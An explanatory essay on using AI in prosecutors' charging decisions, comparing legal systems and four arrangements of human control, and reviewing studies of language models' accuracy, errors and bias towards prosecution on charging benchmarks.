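# Should AI Assist Human Prosecutors or Replace Them?

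## What prosecutors decide, and how much of it a machine could take over

A prosecutor is a lawyer who brings criminal cases on behalf of the state. After the police investigate, the prosecutor reads what they have gathered and makes the charging decision, which is whether to charge a suspect and with which offence. The courts determine guilt.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft that decision. Given a police report, a chatbot will write a charging memorandum within seconds, with statutes and a recommended offence. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* (Andrews and McCants, The New Atlantis, 2026) reports that prosecutors, police officers and court officials increasingly use consumer chatbots for such work, without having to ask permission.

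Governments and prosecution services therefore have to choose between keeping AI as an aid to human prosecutors and letting it take over some or all of their decisions. The choice is hard to discuss in the abstract because prosecution includes tasks as different as transcribing a recording and deciding whether to charge a man who helped his dying wife end her life.

### From police file to verdict

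The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, is a convenient example because it publishes its rules and figures. Its lawyers review files from police and other investigators but do not investigate cases themselves. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026), they made 235,917 charging decisions that year. They charged 156,318 suspects, about two thirds, and decided against prosecuting 35,212. Most of the remaining cases closed administratively. The CPS makes the charging decision in the more serious or complex cases, about 35% of all prosecutions, and the police decide the rest under the same principles.

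Prosecutors start by screening each file, reading it for what is missing as well as what is there. In the lecture *The law in action*, Hill (2023), then head of the CPS, imagined a man called Mark who knew he had a sexually transmitted infection and had unprotected sex with Paul. Paul now has the infection too. Mark is sorry and might well plead guilty, but the prosecutor still has to find out three things that a confession would not settle: whether the two men carry the same strain (if they don't, Mark cannot be the source), whether Paul could have caught it from somebody else, and whether Paul knew of the risk and accepted it.

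Prosecutors make these decisions quickly. In Saxony-Anhalt, a German state of about two million people, each prosecutor closed roughly 757 investigations of known suspects in 2025, according to Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Naumburg's *Jahresbilanz 2025 der Staatsanwaltschaften des Landes Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), the annual summary from the state's chief prosecution office. That is more than three every working day. Few investigations lead to a trial. Of the 149,018 closed in 2024, 8,142 ended in a formal charge, according to the same office's caseload table, *Geschäftsanfall bei den Staatsanwaltschaften*. Prosecutors also sought penal orders against some 12,900 people that year. These are written convictions and sentences that a judge can issue without a trial.

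Then the prosecutor tests the evidence. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Code for Crown Prosecutors*, this means asking whether a court would admit each item, whether it is reliable and credible, and whether other material might change that assessment, including material the police hold but have not yet examined. The prosecutor also has to work out what the defence will say.

Choosing the charge is a separate task, since the same act often fits several offences. If Mark hits Paul, the charge could be battery, with a maximum of six months in prison, or assault occasioning actual bodily harm, with a maximum of five years. The more serious offence requires harm that is "more than transient or trifling", a test that gives prosecutors little guidance, so the CPS adds its own. Damaged teeth, broken bones and cuts that need stitches point to the more serious charge, while grazes and minor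 bruising point to battery. Hill said one purpose of the guidance is that damaged teeth lead to the same level of charge anywhere in England or Wales. The Code also allows prosecutors to choose a charge below the most serious one available where that serves justice.

The prosecutor may also decide not to prosecute, which Americans call a declination. Diversion is a middle course in which the suspect gets treatment, a warning or another programme instead of prosecution.

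After a defendant is charged, the prosecution must give the defence the evidence it will use and any other relevant material, including whatever might weaken its own case. Somebody has to find that material, perhaps by searching a phone or hours of video. The defendant may also offer to plead guilty to some of the charges, or to a lesser one, and the prosecutor decides whether to accept. English prosecutors may accept only if the court can still pass a sentence that matches the seriousness of the offending, and never merely because a plea is convenient. The Code also forbids them to bring extra charges, or to start with a more serious one, just to get a guilty plea.

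Trial is the last stage, and few cases reach it. In 2025-26, guilty pleas ended 78% of the cases that the Crown Prosecution Service completed in magistrates' courts, which handle lesser crimes, and 70% of those in the Crown Court, which handles serious ones. Contested trials that ran to a result made up about 6% of cases in magistrates' courts and about 12% in the Crown Court. For most defendants, no jury or bench weighs the evidence in full, so the prosecutor's assessment of it is the most thorough the state will make.

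### Proving a case and choosing to bring it

A prosecutor deciding whether to charge someone must judge whether they can prove the case and, if so, whether bringing it is in the public interest. People arguing about AI often treat these as one question, though the two judgments require different abilities.

English prosecutors need enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, which means that a conviction is more likely than not. This is lower than the standard at trial, where the court must be sure of guilt. Federal prosecutors in the United States need at least probable cause, the same standard a judge applies before issuing an arrest warrant. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution* sets a higher standard, requiring prosecutors to believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to win a conviction and keep it on appeal.

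Until June 2026, Scottish prosecutors asked whether there was legally sufficient evidence, with corroboration, that a crime had taken place and that the accused had committed it. Under the new code, which the Scottish prosecution service (COPFS) announced in *Revised Prosecution Code published* (2026), they must also find a realistic prospect of conviction. Checking for corroboration is close to working through a list, but judging the prospect of conviction means predicting how a trial will end.

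Under the English and Scottish tests, prosecutors forecast what would happen before a jury that is objective, impartial and reasonable, and that follows the judge's directions. Real juries sometimes fall short of this. The U.S. Department of Justice says a prosecutor may still go ahead when the evidence is sound but the defendant is so popular that jurors will probably acquit. A program trained on past verdicts to predict what juries do would therefore estimate something slightly different from what the rules require, because its predictions would include the prejudices of real jurors, which prosecutors have to leave out.

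The public interest question looks quite different. The Code has seven headings for it: the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim and the victim's circumstances, the suspect's age and maturity, the effect on the community, whether prosecution is a proportionate response, and whether a trial would expose sources of information that need protecting. In Hill's examples, an 11-year-old steals a chocolate bar for the first time, and a driver breaks the rules of the road in an emergency, saves a life and harms no one. Both have committed offences, and the evidence may be overwhelming.

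Assisted suicide is a harder case, since it is a crime in England even when the motive is compassion. While Hill was head of the CPS, the service considered 25 such cases. It prosecuted one person, passed one case on for consideration of more serious charges, and declined to prosecute the other 23. In 12 of those 23, prosecutors had enough evidence but decided that a prosecution was not in the public interest.

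Hill described the public interest decision as a reasoned assessment against published questions, backed by more than 300 pieces of guidance. He denied that it is guesswork or that a prosecutor's personal compassion has any place in it. A language model can work from published questions and written guidance, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to automate the decision. But Hill also warned against adding up the factors on each side. Under the Code, one factor may outweigh several others, and the weights, which nobody has written down, change from case to case.

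When a prosecutor forecasts a conviction and the case goes to trial, the forecast can be compared with the verdict. Declined cases never reach a verdict, so only some forecasts can be checked this way. But no later event shows whether it was right to let the 11-year-old go.

### Systems with discretion, and systems that claim to have little

Prosecutorial discretion is a prosecutor's freedom to choose among lawful options, including not charging an offence that the evidence would prove. Countries differ greatly in how much discretion they acknowledge their prosecutors have.

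In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson told federal prosecutors that they held more power over people's lives, freedom and reputations than anyone else in the country. He reasoned that no prosecutor can pursue every complaint, and that the law contains so many crimes that almost anyone has technically committed one, so prosecutors have to choose their cases. Congress has since added about five hundred crimes a decade. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, starts from Jackson's speech to ask whether a machine as capable as a human could do a prosecutor's job.

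A federal prosecutor who has probable cause can do one of five things: investigate further, prosecute, decline and refer the case to another jurisdiction, decline and arrange diversion or some other non-criminal outcome, or decline and do nothing more. To prosecute, the prosecutor needs both a provable case and a substantial federal interest, and must consider whether another jurisdiction could handle the matter effectively and whether a non-criminal alternative would be adequate. The Justice Department wrote these principles to guide prosecutors without dictating the result in particular cases, and defendants cannot enforce them in court. Judges do enforce a few limits, such as the bans on choosing defendants by race or religion and on punishing someone for using a constitutional right. They apply even those limits deferentially, and Henderson points out that there is essentially no review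 of a decision not to prosecute.

Prosecutorial power in the United States is also divided among separate offices. Federal prosecutors answer to the attorney general and through that office to the president, while state attorneys general and local prosecutors hold independent powers under state law, as R Street Institute's *Lawfare or Justice?* (2026) describes. Luigi Mangione, for example, faced separate state and federal prosecutions over the same 2024 killing in New York. If only one of the two offices in such a case let software recommend charges, the suspect would face one prosecution that used it and one that did not.

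English prosecutors also have discretion, but they work in one national service under one published code, and victims can ask for a review of certain decisions not to charge.

Germany starts from the opposite principle. Section 152 of its code of criminal procedure obliges prosecutors to act on every prosecutable offence for which there are sufficient factual indications, according to the English text in UNODC's *Base de Datos de Legislación*, a United Nations database of legislation. On paper, this leaves prosecutors to decide only whether the evidence is sufficient, which might seem an ideal task for a machine.

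As an exception, section 153 lets prosecutors drop a misdemeanour, the less serious class of offence, if the suspect's guilt is minor and there is no public interest in prosecution. Section 153a lets them drop one on conditions, such as a payment to charity, mediation with the victim or a driving course. A court has to approve, except in more minor cases. Section 154 covers offences that would add little to a penalty the suspect already faces. According to German government figures in the Bundestag's *Justiz unter strukturellem Überlastungsdruck* (2026), 577,586 cases ended under section 153 in 2024, about 43% more than in 2021, and another 158,892 ended under section 153a. The left-wing opposition members who asked for the figures suspected that short-staffed offices were choosing which crimes to pursue, but the figures alone cannot show whether they were right. German prosecutors still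 have to judge the public interest hundreds of thousands of times a year in cases of minor guilt, so a system that could only test evidence would not cover the whole job in Germany either.

### A shooting on a highway in Albuquerque

Andrews and McCants work through one real case, and one of them used to be a trial attorney in the district attorney's office that prosecuted it. In June 2021, a sheriff's deputy in Albuquerque, New Mexico, came upon a car driving erratically on an interstate. Someone in the car opened fire, but nobody was hurt. The driver escaped, and police later identified and arrested him. Early news reports said several shots hit the deputy's car, but none did.

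Attempted murder was legally available. The prosecutor charged aggravated assault on a peace officer, and the choice turned on proof.

In New Mexico, attempted first-degree murder requires a willful and deliberate intent to kill and a substantial step towards doing it. The state's courts have consistently held that firing a weapon does not by itself establish that intent, so the prosecutor went through the evidence element by element, looking for more. The dashboard camera faced forward and never recorded the suspect. Jurors would hear gunfire but not see who held the gun or where it pointed. The deputy's car had no bullet holes, so the prosecutor had no physical evidence there of an aimed shot.

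The prosecutor then had to anticipate the defence. Counsel could argue that the man fired warning shots in frustration, since someone who meant to kill from close range would not have missed, or even that the sounds were fireworks or a car backfiring. The fireworks story would weaken any charge, but a juror who believed the warning-shot story could still convict of assault, though not of attempted murder. If she charged attempted murder, a grand jury (the panel of citizens that decides whether a felony case may go forward) might refuse to indict, or a trial jury might acquit, and a man who had fired a gun near a deputy might go unpunished. Aggravated assault on an officer fit what she could prove. Andrews and McCants add that it carried a comparable sentence, but they give no figures, and the argument for the lesser charge is weaker if the sentences differed widely.

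A judge found probable cause, a grand jury indicted, and the case ended in a conviction. The assault charge was therefore provable, but this doesn't show that attempted murder would have failed, and another prosecutor might reasonably have tested that more serious charge before the grand jury. The decision depended almost entirely on the evidence, since hardly anyone would doubt that the public interest favours prosecuting a person who shoots at the police.

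The complaint and the indictment record the charge but not the prosecutor's reasons for choosing it over the alternative. A system trained on the documents prosecutors file would therefore have thousands of examples of charging decisions, with almost none of the reasoning behind them.

### Four ways of dividing the work

This section distinguishes four arrangements for using AI in prosecution, although the debate treats "assist" and "replace" as the only options. The Albuquerque file shows how each of the four would work.

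**Assistance** means that AI prepares material and a human makes the decision. Software transcribes the dashcam audio, gathers the suspect's earlier arrest reports, finds the New Mexico rulings on intent to kill and perhaps sets out the evidence for each element of each offence. It offers no view on the charge, which the prosecutor decides after reading the material and considering the warning-shot defence. The material can still influence her decision. Andrews and McCants warn that a chatbot working from the news story will probably invent details, such as body camera footage that never existed or a suspect who is visible on video. A prosecutor who trusted a summary that wrongly placed the suspect on video would think her proof of intent much stronger than it was.

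Under **recommendation**, AI proposes a decision or ranks cases, and a human decides after seeing the proposal. The prosecutor now receives the file with a memorandum containing the AI's proposed charge, attempted murder. The proposal could instead be aggravated assault, since two chatbots may well disagree on this case, according to Andrews and McCants. The prosecutor keeps full power to choose, but she starts from the AI's answer and looks for reasons to depart from it. If the memorandum leaves out the defence's fireworks story, she may never think of it.

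A **decision with veto** takes effect unless a human stops it. Suppose the office's system files its chosen charge 48 hours after the police file comes in, unless a prosecutor blocks it first. If the responsible prosecutor spends those two days in court on another case, the suspect can be charged with attempted murder without any human having decided that he should be. This can look very like recommendation, since the same person sees the same screen with the same two buttons, but a recommended charge isn't filed if she does nothing.

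With **replacement**, the AI's decision takes effect without a human considering the individual case. People would still write the charging policy and might audit a sample of results each month, but nobody in the prosecutor's office would look at this shooting before the charge was filed. Some human checks would remain outside the office. In Albuquerque, a judge and a grand jury both had to agree that the case could proceed. But they rule on whether there is enough evidence for the charge, not on whether a different charge would have been wiser. If the system had declined the case, they would have had no charge to review. In the United States, replacement would therefore be most complete in decisions not to prosecute, which already get almost no outside review.

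Andrews and McCants favour a form of assistance that reverses the usual order. In the New Atlantis essay, they propose that an office write down and approve its own charging standards before using AI to compare old and new cases against them. When a charge departs from established practice, the system flags it, and a prosecutor has to explain whether the departure was good judgment or a mistake. They would also require the system to return the same result whenever it is given the same facts and rules, and to record which ones it used. In Albuquerque, such a tool might have flagged the absence of an attempted murder charge, and the prosecutor would have had to write down the reasoning that the indictment leaves out.

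An office can use different arrangements for different tasks. It could hand over transcription completely, with people checking a recording only if a dispute arises. It could have software recommend which items from a seized phone the defence ought to see, have a lawyer review the list, and leave every charging decision to humans. It could also split a single task by type of case or by outcome. An office might let a system drop trivial thefts but forbid it to charge anyone. Somebody who objects to replacement in a murder case may accept it for a parking offence, so people who argue about "AI prosecutors" without naming the task and the arrangement will usually misunderstand each other.

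The phrase "human in the loop" causes the same problem. It means that no decision takes effect until a human has approved it. Assistance and recommendation both fit that description. A decision with veto does not, because it takes effect unless a human blocks it, although a vendor or a minister could easily use the phrase because a human can intervene. Arrangements that do qualify vary widely in how closely the human reviews each case. One prosecutor spends a day on the Albuquerque file, listens to the audio, reads the case law and rejects the proposed charge. Another opens a queue of sixty recommended charges at four in the afternoon and approves them all by five. Both are in the loop, but the second may not have decided anything. This worry is usually called nominal review, meaning human approval without the time, information or independence to reach a different answer.

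## Whether AI can make a charging decision as well as a prosecutor

In 2021, Chinese researchers announced an "AI prosecutor" that could charge people with crimes. They said it was right more than 97% of the time. The Shanghai Pudong People's Procuratorate, China's largest and busiest district prosecution office, built and tested the system, and Shi Yong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead scientist. Shi's team wrote that the system could replace prosecutors in making decisions "to a certain extent", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor' that can press its own charges*.

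The program only chose the charge, and it worked from a description of the case that a person had written. It reduced that text to 1,000 "traits", most of them too small or abstract to mean anything to people, and based its choice on those. A separate tool, System 206, would then assess the evidence. According to The Korea Times' *'More than 97% accuracy': Chinese scientists develop AI 'prosecutor'*, the team trained the program on more than 17,000 cases from 2015 to 2020. The program covered eight common offences: theft, ordinary fraud, credit card fraud, dangerous driving, intentional injury, illegal gambling businesses, obstruction of officials, and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad offence that the authorities often use against dissenters.

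So somebody had already read the file, decided which facts mattered and written them down before the program started. The program could do much of the rest by matching words to charges. A description of a drunk driver mentions a vehicle and a blood test, and a description of an illegal casino mentions bets. Some charges are harder to tell apart, since a street fight might count as intentional injury or as picking quarrels. But the 97% figure doesn't measure how well the program can decide whether a suspect should be charged at all.

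An anonymous prosecutor in Guangzhou objected that such a program could base charges only on past experience and could not foresee how the public would react to a case as society changed. The objection is strongest for vague offences such as picking quarrels. A program trained on charges from 2015 to 2020 will keep charging the same sort of people, even if prosecutors should not have charged them.

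Chinese prosecutors have since moved to large language models, and official descriptions have become more modest. A Shanghai tender for upgrading the prosecutors' model in 2026 describes the work as part of a national programme to build "auxiliary" applications for handling cases (*检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*).

### Accuracy when most suspects deserve prosecution

In a made-up example, a prosecution office receives 10,000 files, of which 8,500 deserve prosecution and 1,500 do not. A system that charges everybody is 85% accurate, but it identifies none of the 1,500 cases that the office should drop.

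A system that does read the files might recommend dropping 2,000 cases, including 1,000 of the 1,500 that should be dropped and 1,000 that should go ahead. It would be right about 8,500 cases in total, so its accuracy would also be 85%. An office that saw only the accuracy figures could not tell the useless system from the one that might be worth having.

Researchers get round this by scoring each outcome separately. *Precision* is the share of the system's "drop" recommendations that are right, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of droppable cases that it finds, here 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67%. The F1 score combines the two in a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

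F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives the second system 0.57 for dropping cases and 0.91 for charging. *Macro-F1* is the average of the scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The second system's macro-F1 is 0.74. The system that charges everybody gets 0.92 for charging and zero for dropping, so its macro-F1 is 0.46.

### A test that includes the cases prosecutors dropped

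Most research on AI and criminal cases cannot show whether a model would correctly decline to charge, because it uses only cases that reached court. In legal judgment prediction, a model predicts the charge or sentence from the facts of a case. The best-known Chinese dataset for this task, CAIL2018, takes those facts from court judgments. COHUBICOL's *Chinese AI and Law dataset (CAIL2018)* notes that they may not match the facts as they stood before judgment. Chinese courts have also acquitted fewer than 0.1% of publicly prosecuted defendants since 2010, so such datasets include almost no one the state decided not to punish.

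*The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) examines an earlier stage, when prosecutors decide whether to charge. Its benchmark, PDP-Bench, contains 4,630 real decisions, covering 190 offences, that Chinese prosecutors published between January 2014 and March 2026. In each case, the prosecutor either charged the suspect or declined on one of three grounds. The first is that the evidence was insufficient. The second is that the conduct was not a crime or the law ruled out liability, for instance because the suspect acted in self-defence or was too young. The third is discretionary, and applies when the suspect was guilty but the offence was minor and needed no punishment. These grounds roughly match three abilities that charging requires: weighing evidence, applying the law, and judging whether a provable case is worth bringing.

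Lu and colleagues ran seven models between February and April 2026. For each case, they gave the model information about the suspect, the history of the investigation, and the facts with a list of the evidence. The model then had to cite the relevant law, write an analysis and choose one of the four outcomes. In this table, accuracy is roughly the share of cases in which a model chose the same outcome as the prosecutor, and the other columns are F1 scores.

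| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Charge | Insufficient evidence | No crime or liability | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 82% | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 78% | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
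| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The accuracy column is nearly worthless because most of these cases ended in a decision to charge. Judging by the published scores, prosecutors charged in between 83% and 87% of them, so a program that charged everybody would have been about as accurate as the best model and more accurate than several others. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B both reach 84%, but the smaller model almost never identifies a case with too little evidence. All seven models beat the charge-everybody program on macro-F1, where it would score only about 0.23.

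The models would probably be less accurate in a real prosecutor's office. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese prosecutors publish their decisions not to prosecute far less often than their indictments, so an actual caseload contains more of the cases that the models find difficult.

Six of the seven models did worst on the two outcomes that depend on law and discretion. The seventh, GPT-OSS-20B, did badly on every kind of declination. Five of the seven scored 0.12 to 0.18 lower in macro-F1 on PDP-Bench than on charge prediction in CAIL2018, even though PDP-Bench has four possible answers and CAIL2018 has more than 200 charges. The Shanghai program, which covered eight offences, had the easier task.

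The models may have scored relatively well on insufficient evidence partly because the case history they received contained a clue. Chinese prosecutors decline to charge on this ground after sending a case back for further investigation, and the history records those investigations. A model could identify many of these cases from the history without weighing the evidence.

Lu and colleagues describe three cases in which prosecutors declined to prosecute but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-performing model, recommended prosecution. In one, a county livestock official certified his nephew's sheep farm for a subsidy of 100,000 yuan although the farm did not qualify. The model treated the official's part in organising the application as conclusive proof that he meant to embezzle the money. The prosecutors thought the evidence was insufficient because the official denied any such intent and never held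 the money, and the only direct evidence of a related bribe came from the man who said he had paid it.

In another case, a village officer invented records of coal-bed gas compensation worth 47,550 yuan. The model classed him as a state functionary, for whom embezzlement becomes a crime at 30,000 yuan. But village officers count as state functionaries only when they do work listed in the law, and handing out this compensation was not on the list. He therefore came under the rule for company employees, where the threshold was 60,000 yuan, and had committed no crime.

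The remaining case involved a driver who caused a fatal accident, turned himself in, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. The model identified the offence and the mitigating facts, but treated those facts as reasons for a lighter sentence, while the prosecutors treated them as reasons not to prosecute. It is harder to say that the model was wrong here than in the embezzlement cases, where it seems to have made mistakes that a supervisor could point to. Another prosecutor might well have charged the driver.

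### Attempts to raise the scores

Poor scores would matter less if an office could fix them with better instructions or more training, so Lu and colleagues tried four remedies. They tested two of these on a sample of 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, and ran each case eight times. Scores are higher on this sample than on the full benchmark because the sample contains fewer prosecutions for a model to drop by mistake.

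Letting the models reason for longer before answering often helped them identify cases where the evidence was too thin or no crime had taken place. GPT-5.4's score on no-crime cases rose from 0.54 with no extra reasoning to 0.78 with a medium amount. But its score for discretionary decisions fell from 0.45 to 0.38 over the same range, and to 0.24 at the highest setting. The best amount of reasoning differed between models, so an office could not simply choose the highest setting.

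The study also tested better instructions, either by adding legal definitions of the four outcomes or by showing the model one worked example of a decision. Both improved macro-F1 for four of the five models in this part of the study. But some models did better with the definitions and others with the example. The best score for discretionary decisions under any instructions was 0.72.

Lu and colleagues also compared models trained on legal material with the general-purpose base models they were built from. LawLLM-7B scored half as high as its base model on the full benchmark, with a macro-F1 of 0.21 compared with 0.42. A second legal model performed about as well as its base model. A third, LegalOne, did better than its base model on all three kinds of declination but worse at recognising cases that prosecutors had charged.

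The last remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on cases and is rewarded for each correct answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,000 decisions by prosecutors at a time, raising the share of one type of declination to 40% and then to 55%. The model learned to give that answer more often. After the heaviest training on cases declined for insufficient evidence, it found 91% of such cases, up from 24%. But only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were correct, down from 64%, so a prosecutor relying on it would have dropped many sound cases.

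The researchers conclude that rewarding a model for the right label does not teach it the reasons for that label. This fits the Albuquerque shooting, where the court papers gave the charge but not the reasons. But the researchers tried reinforcement learning only on this small model, so the result does not show what a leading model would learn from a few thousand files in which prosecutors had written down their reasons.

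### The default to prosecution

Another experiment tested whether a chatbot would notice when a case ought to be dropped. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) collected 20 real police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City of arrests for shoplifting, drug possession, or possession with intent to sell. They wrote a second version of each report with a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency or procedural error. Four were moderate and might make evidence unreliable or inadmissible. Eight were severe, such as a fact that contradicted a necessary part of the offence or a serious police violation of the suspect's constitutional rights.

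They then asked ChatGPT for a memo on each case and a score showing how strongly it favoured filing charges. They used four prompts, one short and one detailed from a prosecutor, and one short and one detailed from a defence lawyer. They ran each report with 30 suspect names, half typical of Black men and half of white men, and also stated the suspect's race. They repeated every combination 30 times, producing more than 140,000 memos.

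ChatGPT's average score was above 50, which meant filing charges, for virtually every report and prompt unless the report contained a severe flaw. A prosecutor's prompt produced scores about seven points higher than a defence lawyer's when both were detailed. The following table, calculated from the regression that Pulvino and colleagues published, shows how many points each kind of flaw took off the score.

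| Prompt | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, from a prosecutor | 4 | 6 | 32 |
| Detailed, from a defence lawyer | 4 | 6 | 35 |
| Short, from a prosecutor | 3 | 3 | 28 |
| Short, from a defence lawyer | 2 | 1 | 15 |

A four-point drop for a minor flaw may be about right, since these flaws were designed to leave the main evidence intact. The moderate flaws barely moved the score, which is more worrying because they might have created reasonable doubt. When the prompt was short, as a busy prosecutor with little experience of chatbots would probably write it, even severe flaws did not reliably bring the score below 50. In one drug case, the memo mentioned that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would go ahead. In a shoplifting case, the police report said that the suspects had paid for the items, but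 the memo said they had not.

The suspect's race made almost no difference to the score. White suspects scored about half a point higher than Black suspects, and the gap did not depend on how serious the flaw was. Pulvino and colleagues calculated that the experiment could detect differences of roughly one to two and a half points, so it would have detected a large gap.

They call the overall pattern a prosecutorial default bias and suspect it comes from the training data. Charging documents assert that the defendant committed the crime, police reports take the police's point of view, and more than 90% of convictions come from guilty pleas. Cases that prosecutors drop produce fewer documents. People tend to defer to a machine's suggestions (automation bias), and a prosecutor who deferred to such memos would charge in cases that needed more scrutiny.

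Although there were many memos, the evidence is limited because they all came from 20 reports about three types of minor crime. Nobody asked human prosecutors to score the same reports, so there is no way to know how much lower the scores should have been. The defence lawyer's prompt asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score might be a good forecast and does not show that the model sided with the prosecution against its own user. The prosecutor's short prompt also used a ten-point scale and left out diversion as an option, so its lack of detail may not explain all of the difference in results between the short and detailed prompts.

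The experiment also used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI has since released the GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6 families. Pulvino and colleagues argue that newer models will have leanings of their own and that someone has to test for them. Their argument is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect newer models to lean the same way as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Whether newer models still lean towards charging

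PDP-Bench, which tested seven newer models, offers some evidence that stronger models do not default to prosecution more often. The models that did better at ordinary charge prediction were more often right when they recommended prosecution, but they also tended to recommend declination in more of the cases that prosecutors had charged. This second pattern is weak, since it rests on only seven models. The stronger models still made mistakes in both directions.

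Small models still lean heavily towards charging. Before its extra training, Qwen3-8B agreed with prosecutors 87% of the time on whether to charge, but it identified only 24% of the cases with insufficient evidence, 27% of those with no crime or liability, and 16% of those where prosecutors used their discretion not to charge. This bias matters because an office that wants to keep police files on its own computers may well choose a small model.

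*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026), a later test from South Korea, used 3,412 real criminal judgments that had ended in acquittal. An existing system, trained on innocent cases that researchers had made up, found 83% of these defendants guilty. Jeong and Lee then had a general model play both judge and defence lawyer. The judge decided in turn whether the act was an offence, whether anything justified it, and whether the defendant was responsible. At each step, the defence lawyer challenged the judge's provisional answer, and the judge had to reconsider. The share of acquitted defendants found guilty fell to 17%.

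In Jeong and Lee's results on a Chinese benchmark that includes guilty defendants, adding the defence lawyer cut wrongful findings of guilt from 53% of innocent cases to 11%, but it also raised the share of guilty defendants whom the system cleared from 4% to 34%. They say the lawyer shifts the system's threshold for finding guilt rather than improving its reasoning.

Designers can therefore weaken a model's default to prosecution if they accept that more guilty people will go free. How many is acceptable is a policy question. Jeong and Lee begin from the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, but a prosecution service that dropped a third of its good cases would not last long. A system that could more reliably distinguish the guilty from the innocent would make this trade-off less severe. Jeong and Lee's models were all small, with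 seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the exact figures are weak evidence about the best systems.

The South Korean data also cannot show that prosecutors do better. Human prosecutors would score zero on this test, because they chose to bring all 3,412 cases. An acquittal does not prove that the charge was a mistake, however, since prosecutors work to a lower standard than courts.

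The current leading models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all came out after Lu and colleagues ran their tests. Neither PDP-Bench nor the South Korean study covers them, so scores from the spring of 2026 may no longer hold.

### A program that beat prosecutors in New Orleans

The clearest case of a machine outperforming prosecutors is much older and doesn't involve a language model. *Algorithms as Prosecutors* (Amaranto, Ash and colleagues, 2017) used records of about 280,000 cases from the New Orleans district attorney's office between 1988 and 1999. Prosecutors there screened each arrest and either accepted or dropped the charges. The paper's model predicted whether a person whose charges the office dropped would be arrested again within five years. About half of these people were rearrested. The model was right 76% of the time, compared with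 60% for a simple rule based on age and the seriousness of the charge.

Some screeners charged more often than others, which made it possible to compare the model with people. In the cases that lenient screeners had handled, the model selected additional people to charge, riskiest first, until the charge rate matched that of the strict screeners. The resulting rearrest rate was 5% to 9% lower than the strict screeners' rate. None of 1,000 random selections of additional people produced the same improvement.

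The design is meant to address the selective labels problem. The records show whether people were rearrested after the office dropped their cases, but not whether the people it charged would have been rearrested if it had let them go. The model therefore learned only from people whom prosecutors had chosen to release, and the prosecutors may have had good reasons for those choices that nobody entered in the database.

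Suppose a screener releases 19-year-old burglars only when a parent and an employer come in to vouch for them. The database records the age and the offence but not the visit. In that data, 19-year-old burglars who go free seldom get into trouble again, so a model trained on it will recommend releasing the next one, even if he has nobody to vouch for him.

Amaranto and colleagues took their additional people only from those whom lenient screeners had released, so they knew what each of them went on to do. But the comparison is fair only if strict and lenient screeners received similar cases. The researchers acknowledge that the office may have divided the work by type of crime, in which case some of the model's advantage could reflect differences in the cases screeners handled. They also measured the result on the same data they had used to choose between versions of the model, and had not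 yet run the model on the 25,068 arrestees they had set aside for a final test.

After the suspect's age, the factor the model relied on most appears to be how long the prosecutor had been a lawyer. That may help to predict rearrest, perhaps because experienced prosecutors handled different cases, but it is not a defensible reason to charge a suspect.

A more basic objection is that the legal test for charging is based on proof and the public interest, not the risk of rearrest. Prosecutors have to release a man with a long record if there is no evidence against him, but by the study's measure his release would count as a mistake if the police later arrested him for something else. Amaranto and colleagues concede that the screeners may have been predicting whether they could win the case rather than whether the defendant would be rearrested. They reply that any prosecutor's office presumably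 cares about rearrests.

The reply is right about part of the decision. When an office has more provable cases than it can bring, an estimate of future risk might help it choose among them. The model would then rank cases only after a lawyer had tested the evidence. The researchers suggested using it to aid screeners' judgment, not replace it.

### When the prosecutor is the answer key

PDP-Bench marks a model wrong whenever it disagrees with the prosecutor who handled the case. That is a sensible way to build a large test, but it assumes the prosecutor was right. The statute book has an answer for the village officer's 47,550 yuan, but the benchmark's answer for the driver whose victim's family forgave him is just what one office decided.

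PDP-Bench gives no figure for how often prosecutors agree with one another, so the low scores for discretionary decisions may reflect poor judgement by the models, disagreement among Chinese prosecutors, or both. Suppose that two experienced prosecutors separately read the same 100 borderline files and reach the same decision in 75. A model that agreed with one of them in 75 files would be doing as well as a colleague, and a model that agreed in 95 would be copying that person's habits, good and bad, including any racial disparity in whom they charge.

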